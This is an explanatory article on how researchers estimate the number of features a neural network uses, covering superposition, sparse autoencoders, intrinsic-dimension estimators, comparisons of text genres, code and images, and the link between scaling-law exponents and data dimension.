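# Estimating how many features a model needs for code, mathematics, language or images

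## What is being counted

A neural network such as a large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to produce an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how those numbers produce the model's behaviour. Much of the field assumes that the numbers at each layer encode a large set of separate properties of the input, known as features. One feature might mark text in Arabic script, another a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, another an error in a piece of code. Nobody can count a model's features directly, so researchers estimate the number indirectly, and their estimates do not all measure the same thing.

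The number of features determines the size of any complete description of a model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued that nobody can search or list the possible internal states of a large network, because the space of those states grows exponentially with the size of the model. Understanding the network therefore requires splitting it into parts, called features, that people can study one at a time. Listing them takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported such a list for a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The computation required rose with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The largest run had 34 million features, and the paper still called the result incomplete.

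### Activations and directions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a layer produces an activation, which is a vector of d numbers. Image models do the same for each small patch of a picture. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The model's designers choose d, which is called the dimension or width of the layer. It is 512 in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small research model, and much larger in commercial models.

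Some neurons, each of which is a single number in the vector, stand for one property. Many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all d numbers. How far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a classic example from earlier work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". One direction seems to represent gender and another royalty.

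The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots$$

where each f is a direction and each a is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a strong version, on which every concept is best represented in this way, from a weak one, on which only some concepts are. The weak version has good support, since adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year appear to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, and it is not obvious whether such a circle should enter a count as one feature, as two directions, or as seven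 days.

That is one symptom of a wider problem, the lack of a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, "cat plus car" qualifies as well as "cat" and "car", and the count has no limit. If a feature has to be something that people understand, the count leaves out anything a protein-folding model may have learned about chemistry that no chemist has noticed. They settled on defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. This condition lowers the count, because more properties of the input can be read from a model's activations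 than the model uses. Many can be read even from the activations of a network with random, untrained weights.

### Superposition

A layer of width d can store more than d features, because the features' directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, in which a reading taken along one direction also picks up a trace of every overlapping feature that is active. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together.

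Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a small network, which they trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present on all inputs, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

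### How a sparse autoencoder works

In that experiment the features were known from the start. In a trained language model they are not, and the main tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple form of it. An encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix with one row for each learned unit, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative results to zero. What comes out is a code c, a long list of strengths that are mostly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each unit's direction by its strength and adding up the products. Training adjusts the matrix and the constants to minimise

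$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity in the code, with the weight α setting the exchange rate between them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE has exactly these directions in both encoder and decoder, with no added constants, and the input contains only the first feature, at strength 2. The activation is then (2, 0), and the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and setting them to zero leaves the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), so two numbers have carried one of three possible features without error.

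Adding the feature along (−0.5, 0.87) at strength 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code is therefore (1.5, 0, 0), which omits the added feature. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75 out of a squared length of 3. The true code, (2, 1, 0), would rebuild the activation perfectly. It has a loss of 3α, while the code with the missing feature has a loss of 0.75 + 1.5α, so the true code has the lower loss only when α is below 0.5. A researcher who raises the penalty past that point will see one feature on this input where there are two. For some activations, no setting can recover the features. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is identical to that of an input with no features.

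In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers set the number of active units directly.

Many papers call the learned units "features", which adds to a confusion that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) documents. In interpretability research, "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an SAE unit or a node in a circuit diagram, while the neighbouring field of causal representation learning assumes that a set of true factors generated the data. "Latent" is the safer word for an SAE unit, since researchers still have to establish whether a given latent matches a feature of the model.

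Four measurements describe a trained SAE:

- **Dictionary size** is the total number of latents, which researchers choose before training starts.
- **L0** is the number of latents active on one input, usually as an average.
- **Explained variance** compares the SAE's squared error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. It equals one minus the ratio of the two, so a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.
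- **A dead latent** is one that never fires on a large sample, commonly 10 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
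| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Much of the dead share in the larger dictionaries reflects the training method, so its rise is weak evidence that they had run out of features to learn. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of their latents died when they took no countermeasures. When they gave the encoder a better starting point and added a training term for dead latents, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

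### Inventory, activity and width

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the number of features that occur anywhere in a domain, usually written M; the number active on a single input, K; and the width of the layer, d. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) distinguishes them formally.

Suppose a toy domain has M = 1,000 features, K = 5 of them are active on each input, and the layer has d = 100 dimensions. A typical feature then appears on one input in 200. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose the five active features, so a list of a thousand features is useful because it can describe trillions of possible states. The layer has to use superposition because there are ten times as many features as dimensions.

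Each of the three numbers can change while the other two stay the same. If the domain grows from one programming language to ten, M might rise towards 10,000, but a given line of code may still involve about five features, and the layer is as wide as before. If the inputs become denser, say because each line of code now does as much as ten did before, K rises to 50 without any new features in the inventory. If an engineer trains a wider model with d = 1,000, every feature can have its own perpendicular direction and superposition is no longer necessary, although the domain has not changed. How well a layer can keep its features apart depends on all three numbers.

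Measurements support this for M and K. Across the three Claude dictionaries, size grew 32-fold while the average number of active features stayed under 300, so that average alone could not distinguish the smallest dictionary from the largest.

K is hard to measure even by itself. Deng and colleagues built artificial activations with a known number of active features, decomposed them, and found that counting the non-zero entries overestimated that number. A better measure divides the sum of the entries by the largest one. For a code with five entries of 1 and ten stray entries of 0.02, the plain count is 15 and the better measure is 5.2. The better measure tracked the true number up to about 20 active features and then flattened out. L0 therefore describes the code an SAE produces, and it may differ from the number of features that were present.

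### Required, represented and found

M is also ambiguous because it could refer to any of three counts. The first is the number of distinctions a task requires. Predicting the next token of a computer program, for example, requires telling an open bracket from a closed one and a comment from a line that will run. The second is the number of features a given model represents at a given layer, and the third is the number of latents found by a given dictionary trained on that layer. The question of how many concepts code needs is about the distinctions the task requires, but most measurements count the latents in a dictionary.

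The five-feature experiment shows that the number of features a task requires can differ from the number a model represents. The task always contained five features and the layer always had two dimensions, but the network represented two, four or five features depending on how often they occurred. A model can therefore represent fewer features than the task contains for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It can also represent more, since a model trained on all kinds of text will represent many features that are not needed for the page of code it is processing.

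The gap between the number of features a model represents and the number a dictionary finds is at least as wide. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, so the number of features represented was the same each time. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary may be features that a smaller one missed, and others may be finer pieces of a feature it had already found, which is known as feature splitting. We can't tell which they are from how well the dictionary reconstructs the layer's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one latent active at a time could have a separate latent for every possible activation, and would reconstruct them all perfectly while revealing no structure.

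An SAE with exactly as many latents as there are features can still miss almost all of them. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, artificial activations were generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and each SAE had 3,200 latents. Two widely used types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent pointing close to them. A TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the difference came almost entirely from the type of SAE. Researchers can't check for this failure in the same way in a real model, because they don't know its true directions.

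The represented number may not be a definite quantity. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. If they are only a description, the count depends on the description chosen. Their evidence suggests that features are more than that. They trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, trained a dictionary on it, and looked for counterparts to the latents they had studied. The latent for Arabic script had a counterpart whose activity correlated with its own at 0.91. Such agreement shows that a particular feature is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't establish how many such features there are.

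## Intrinsic dimension of text, code and images

Researchers can study a layer without training a dictionary on it, using the shape of its activations. Each activation is a point in the layer's space, and a large set of inputs produces a cloud of points. The intrinsic dimension of the cloud is the number of directions in which it varies locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet. Activations also seem to vary in far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates between 5 and 38 for models whose layers have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

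Because of how the estimators work, intrinsic dimensions of 10 for prose and 5 for code would not mean that code has half as many features.

### From distances to a dimension

Most estimators use only the distances between points. They rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions.

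The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, turns this into a formula. It finds the k nearest neighbours of a point x and sorts their distances from the smallest, T₁, to the largest, T_k. If the density of points is even around x, the chance that one of the closer neighbours lies within a fraction u of the distance T_k is u^d. In one dimension, half of these neighbours lie within half the distance. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does, so nearly all the distances are close to T_k. The value of d that makes the observed distances most likely is

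$$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose five points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 5 and 11. With k = 3, the point at 0 has neighbours at distances 1, 4 and 5. The logarithms of 5/1 and 5/4 are 1.61 and 0.22, their average is 0.92, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.92, or 1.09. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) gets one figure for a whole dataset by averaging the logarithms over all the points before inverting, with k = 20.

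A simpler estimator, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, at distances r₁ and r₂. Under the same assumption of even density, the logarithm of r₂/r₁ has an average of 1/d. For N points the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum \ln (r_2/r_1)}$$

The same five points give:

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 |
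| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 0.15 |

The logarithms add up to about 5.1, so the estimate is 5/5.1, or 0.98, close to the true value of 1. The estimate would be the same if the line ran through a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the distances would not change. Five points are far too few in practice. For example, the estimate is 1.66 for points at positions 0, 2, 3, 7 and 12, which also lie on a line.

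TwoNN is often very sensitive to noise because it relies on the smallest distances in the data, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. A small random error in every coordinate turns a line into a thin, fuzzy tube, which looks high-dimensional from close up. A variant called GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, so researchers can see how the estimate changes with scale.

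Persistent homology dimension comes from topology and is based on how separate points join into connected pieces as the scale gets coarser. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can also be defined with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. As more points come from the same shape, the total length of the tree grows roughly in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points and d is the dimension. On a line, the length stays about the same because new points only divide existing links. On a surface, four times as many points make the tree twice as long. In ten dimensions they make it 3.48 times as long, and in twenty dimensions 3.73 times. Because these last two factors are so close, a slight error in measuring the growth causes a large error in the estimate when the dimension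 is high.

### Why the dimension is not a feature count

A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension of its activations cannot exceed the layer's number of dimensions. Intrinsic dimension therefore cannot be a count of the feature inventory M.

In the toy domain described earlier, with M = 1,000 features of which K = 5 are active on each input, the intrinsic dimension would measure K rather than M. If the same five features stay active and only their strengths vary, the activations fill a five-dimensional piece of the layer's space. Each set of five features fills a different piece, and there are about 8 trillion such pieces. From any typical point, the activations can move in five independent directions without changing which features are active, so an ideal local estimate is 5. With M = 2,000 there would be about 265 trillion pieces,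 and the ideal estimate would still be 5.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) critiques these methods using a mathematical result that gives the same answer. A finite collection of smooth pieces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece, however many pieces there are. The local dimension therefore tracks K and carries almost no information about M.

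Intrinsic dimension is also an imperfect measure of K, the number of features active at once. A feature that is either absent or present at one fixed strength adds nothing to the dimension, because it doesn't vary smoothly. The days of the week, if they lie on a circle, add at most one dimension, although the circle needs two directions. A bigger problem is that the estimate reflects K only if a point's nearest neighbours have the same five active features as the point itself. In a sample of 10,000 inputs from a domain with 8 trillion combinations, hardly any two inputs do. The neighbours then have other combinations of features, so the estimate also depends on how the regions for different combinations are arranged and how many points the researcher collected. The total number of features, M, can therefore affect the estimate, but nobody has a way to calculate M from it.

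### Tokens in a document, documents in a domain

Every token has its own activation, so researchers have to choose which activations to include in the cloud. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used all the tokens of one document at a time. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, and cut each to its first 1,024 tokens. They then estimated the dimension at every layer of four models and got values around 10. Other researchers form a cloud from many texts, using only the last token of each, whose activation carries information about everything before it. Their estimates are typically around 40.

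Shuffling the tokens of each document can change the dimensions of these clouds in opposite directions. Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raised the dimension within documents, whereas earlier work by Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the dimension across documents. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that tokens in a coherent text are related in meaning, which keeps their cloud low-dimensional until shuffling breaks the relation. The cloud of last tokens mainly reflects the mixture of texts in the collection. A comparison of dimension between kinds of text is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which cloud was measured.

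The cloud across documents is more relevant to how many features a domain contains, since a single paper on kidney disease covers only a small part of medicine. However, most comparisons of genres use the tokens within documents.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) represented each short excerpt from the Pile by its last token and estimated the dimension around that point from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts. The estimates varied widely within a layer, which an average would hide. A set of 46 descriptors, such as sentence length, parts of speech and word frequency, accounted for 51% of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B and 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. The way a text is written therefore has a large influence on its dimension, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between domains to their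 subject matter.

### Scientific prose, encyclopedias and fiction

Pedashenko and colleagues made the broadest comparison of genres. They started with 261,758 texts by people and language models, including scientific abstracts, news, Wikipedia articles, reviews, forum posts and short stories. They dropped texts with fewer than 150 tokens, for which the estimates were unstable, and texts whose persistent homology dimension was unstable or outside the range from 2 to 18. That left 172,750 texts. They estimated the dimension of each text's token cloud in three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa-base, using persistent homology, MLE, TwoNN and TLE, another nearest-neighbour method.

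The mean persistent homology dimension was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic and news text, and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. Among the public sources, medical papers from PubMed scored lowest and stories written in response to online prompts scored highest. The order of the genres was nearly the same in all three models. The four estimators agreed reasonably well, with correlations above 0.45 for every pair. Model size had little effect. In a series of Qwen3 models, the median rose only from 9.4 to 10.4 as layer width grew from 1,024 to 5,120.

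These figures probably don't count concepts, since a medical paper has a lower figure than a forum post. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension correlates with lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text relative to its length. On Gemma's activations, the correlation was 0.47 with a standard measure of lexical diversity and −0.40 with the repetition of content words between neighbouring sentences. Sentence structure had little effect. Scientific prose repeats its technical terms, so it has more repetition than fiction. The activations of a repeated word tend to lie close together, which shortens the spanning tree.

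Two other results from Pedashenko and colleagues show how much wording can change the estimates. They measured 189 texts that each exist in versions for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. The elementary versions had a mean intrinsic dimension of 9.5 and the advanced versions 12.5, a larger gap than between science and fiction, although all versions of a text cover the same subject. They still consider genre the stronger influence, because even the elementary versions scored above scientific prose. They also scrambled the letters inside each word, using the same scrambled form each time the word appeared. This raised the median in Gemma from 8.7 to 11.2, although scrambling hardly adds concepts to a text. The median in RoBERTa barely changed.

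In the same study, Pedashenko and colleagues examined how many linear directions a text's tokens occupy. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. A text's intrinsic dimension correlated most strongly with the share of variance in its leading components when about 60 components were counted. The researchers conclude that the tokens lie on a strongly curved shape, with about 10 dimensions locally and about 60 linear dimensions globally. The evidence for the figure of 60 is indirect, because a correlation that peaks at 60 components doesn't show that 60 are enough to describe the text.

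The length of the text also limits any such figure. A cloud of 150 tokens cannot extend in more than 149 linear directions, whatever it is about. Chun and colleagues worked out the effect for a related measure, the participation ratio, which counts principal components but gives little weight to those with little variance. For P points recorded on Q neurons, the measured value γ̂ and the true value γ are related approximately by

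$$\frac{1}{\hat{\gamma}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

With 200 tokens, 2,000 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured value would be about 65.

### How vocabulary can reverse a comparison

A correlation with lexical diversity doesn't show that vocabulary causes the differences. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested this by comparing nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. They used 10,000 occurrences of each from Wikipedia, and the GRIDE estimator with the 64th and 128th neighbours. In a sample with more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, which fits the intuition that they carry more varied meanings. But prepositions had the higher dimension when the sample had 25 words of each kind, with 400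 occurrences of each word.

This happens because the estimate depends on which points are neighbours. Occurrences of the same word form a cluster. If a sample of N activations contains n different words in equal numbers, each word has m = N/n occurrences. When k is smaller than m, all of a point's neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. When k is at least twice m, both neighbours that GRIDE compares must be occurrences of other words, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is laid out. The change begins at n = N/k, which here is 10,000/128, or about 78 words. The first comparison was therefore between two different quantities. The 2,600 nouns had about four occurrences each, so their estimate was about the vocabulary, while the 43 prepositions averaged about 233 each, so their estimate was mostly about contexts.

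Osman and colleagues confirmed the predicted point of change in eight models and with both MLE and GRIDE. They did not compare genres but warn that samples from a specialised technical domain might form a tighter cluster than general text and so distort a comparison in a similar way. Source code seems especially prone to this problem because brackets, keywords and variable names recur constantly.

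### Figures for code, mathematics and images

Estimates for code are rare. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, measured three collections: programs in the database language SQL, the web pages of OpenWebText, and TinyStories, simple children's stories written by a language model. They trained a separate model with 125 million parameters on each collection, took 32 random tokens from each document at the final layer, mixed them, and applied MLE with k = 20 to batches of 4,096 tokens. OpenWebText had an estimated dimension of 15.6. Both OpenWebText and the SQL code had higher estimated dimensions than the simple English prose of TinyStories.

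The absolute values depend heavily on the set-up. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also applied MLE to OpenWebText and TinyStories, but used the middle layers of GPT-2 models. It adopted values of 45 for OpenWebText, 32 for the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103, and 23 for TinyStories. Its figure for OpenWebText is almost three times Havrilla and Liao's, and even its figure for the children's stories in TinyStories is higher than theirs for OpenWebText. A figure for code from one study and a figure for prose from the other could therefore differ greatly only because the studies used different models and layers.

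There is even less evidence for mathematics. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applied MLE with k = 20 to compare the layers of a model. It used activations from 50 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with at most 30 generated tokens per problem and therefore at most 1,500 points per layer. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives mathematical problem solving a lower dimension than language, but it infers the dimension from loss curves and describes its values as order-of-magnitude estimates.

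Researchers have studied the intrinsic dimension of images for longer than that of text or code. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied MLE to seven well-known image collections and found dimensions far below the number of pixels. The collections ranked in the same order for all three values of k they tried. They also checked the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator with only ten inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled around 10. Havrilla and Liao cite figures from Min and colleagues of about 20 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects), about 20 for CelebA (celebrity faces) and about 40 for the much more varied ImageNet.

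Some estimators are less dependable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position and lighting, so the true dimension should be 3. TwoNN gave 3.5 and MLE 4.3, while two methods based on principal components gave 10.1 and 25.7. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, for which researchers expect a value between 8 and 11, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

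| Data | Points in the cloud | Estimator | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific prose | Tokens of one text | Persistent homology | about 8 | Pedashenko and colleagues |
| Fiction and opinion | Tokens of one text | Persistent homology | about 10.5 | Pedashenko and colleagues |
| SQL code | Tokens from many files, final layer | MLE | higher than TinyStories | Havrilla and Liao |
| OpenWebText | Tokens from many pages, final layer | MLE | 15.6 | Havrilla and Liao |
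| OpenWebText | Tokens from the collection, middle layers | MLE | 45 | *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* |
| TinyStories | Tokens from the collection, middle layers | MLE | 23 | *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* |
| Sculpted face | 698 images, as pixels | Eight estimators | 3.5 to 25.7 | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
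| Handwritten digit 1 | 6,742 images, as pixels | Eight estimators | 7.9 to 84.7 | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |

The image rows describe the data itself and the text rows describe a model's activations, so the table can't be used to compare images with text.

### The case against the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimators do not recover the intrinsic dimension of activations. Their first objection is that the estimators give values that are too low when the true dimension is high. Researchers have long known this and usually call their estimates lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE on artificial data of known dimension and found that the shortfall grows drastically as the dimension increases. Some current models have layers with thousands of dimensions, so low estimates for activations are weak evidence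 that the true dimension is low.

The paper's main argument is a proof that the error in these estimates varies from layer to layer. If the estimates were consistently too low, they could still be compared, because the larger of two true dimensions would usually get the larger estimate. The proof uses the fact that most layers are Lipschitz, meaning that for some number L, the layer never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. This holds for matrix multiplication, setting negative numbers to zero, and the usual forms of normalisation. It also holds for attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, as long as the inputs stay within bounds.

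The proof defines the dimension at a point by how quickly the share of the data inside a ball around that point shrinks as the ball's radius goes to zero. In d dimensions, the share shrinks like the radius to the power d. A layer sends everything in a ball of radius r around an input point into a ball of radius Lr around the output point, where L is a constant. The output ball therefore contains at least as large a share of the data as the input ball. Multiplying the radius by a constant doesn't change the power, so the share cannot shrink faster after the layer than before it. The dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

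Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In all three models, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers, then levelled off or fell. Many earlier studies had found the same pattern and interpreted it as a sign that the model was forming abstractions. But if the true dimension can't rise, the estimates don't track even its relative changes from layer to layer.

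However, the proof concerns infinitely small distances, while the estimators use the distances between actual data points. Suppose that 100 points lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide. The strip looks like a line at the scale of the gaps between points, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 throughout, consistent with the proof. An estimate can therefore rise because a layer has changed the arrangement of the data, even though the dimension has not increased.

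Under the strict definition, a language model's activations have intrinsic dimension zero, whether the text is code, mathematics or fiction. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its first layer can produce only finitely many different token vectors. The set of all finite prompts is infinite but countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the activations at every later layer are countable too. Any finite or countable set of points has dimension zero. This doesn't apply to images, because the theory treats their brightness values as continuous.

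According to Schulte and Rügamer, the estimates respond to the spread of variance. The distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts over the early layers, which pushes the ratios between them towards one and raises the estimates. If the distances r₁ and r₂ are 1 and 1.5, the inverse of ln(r₂/r₁) is 2.5. If both distances increase by 10, it is 22.5. Schulte and Rügamer also calculated an entropy from the variances along the principal components, which is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few directions hold most of it. This differs from the entropy of SAE activations, which can serve as a weighted feature count. Across the layers of both language and image models, the entropy of the variances rose and fell in much the same way as the estimated dimension.

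The resemblance between the curves supports their interpretation but does not prove it, and they leave a formal account to later work. Results from Pedashenko and colleagues also fit this interpretation. In the activations of Gemma and Qwen, texts with a larger share of their variance in the first principal component had markedly lower estimates of intrinsic dimension.

### Which genre comparisons survive

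The proof about layers does not rule out comparing two genres at the same layer of the same model. But the result about finite vocabularies means that neither prose nor code has a true dimension for the estimates to approach, so a difference between the estimates can only describe how the activations are arranged at the scale of the sample.

In that limited sense, the order of the prose genres holds up fairly well. In three models that differ in design, scientific text scored below news and encyclopedic text, which scored below fiction and opinion. Schulte and Rügamer did not test persistent homology dimension, but its correlations with the estimators they tested were above 0.67. The order is evidence that the tokens of a scientific abstract are more tightly arranged than those of a story. It is poor evidence that science involves fewer features, because nobody matched the genres for vocabulary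 and repetition, and the comparison of nouns with prepositions reversed under matching.

The order of TinyStories, WikiText-103 and OpenWebText was also the same in GPT-2 models of four sizes, and Havrilla and Liao found the same order for the two collections that both studies used. Their result for SQL is weaker because they used a separate model for each collection, so a difference between SQL and TinyStories could come from the models as well as from the data.

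Figures from different studies cannot be compared, since the same web text was estimated at 15.6 in one and 45 in another. Claims about proportions, such as fiction being 30% more complex than science, are also unfounded, because the estimators' error changes with the dimension. None of these studies ran a fair test of code against prose, which would use one model, one layer and one estimator, with the same number of distinct tokens in each sample and the same number of occurrences of each token.

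## What model scaling laws imply about the size of a domain

Researchers can also estimate the size of a domain solely from how well models predict, without examining activations. They train models of many sizes on the same kind of data and measure how quickly the errors shrink as the models grow. One might expect the errors to shrink more slowly in a domain with more to learn.

The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the loss in several domains with the formula

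$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because the data is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Doubling the parameters cuts the reducible loss by 21% if α is 0.34, but by less than 5% if α is 0.07.

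### The exponent as a dimension

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derive the scaling exponent from the intrinsic dimension of the data. They assume that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and approximates the right answer separately on each small patch.

If the patches are cubes of side s, covering the surface takes about s^(−d) of them. The number of patches a network can fit is proportional to its number of parameters, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A linear approximation within a patch has an error proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which gives

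$$L - L_\infty \propto N^{-4/d}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}$$

Halving s cuts the reducible loss 16-fold in any dimension, but it takes 4 times as many patches in two dimensions and 256 times as many in eight. So α is 2 in two dimensions and 0.5 in eight. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of training data. More examples leave smaller gaps on the surface, and the loss falls with the same exponent.

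Sharma and Kaplan tested the relation with random "teacher" networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, and 4/α closely matched the dimension of the students' activations. The match was worse for language models, whose exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, while nearest-neighbour estimates gave at least 90. The theory allows for this gap because a network can learn a function with a simple structure faster than the formula predicts, so 4/α is only a lower bound on the dimension.

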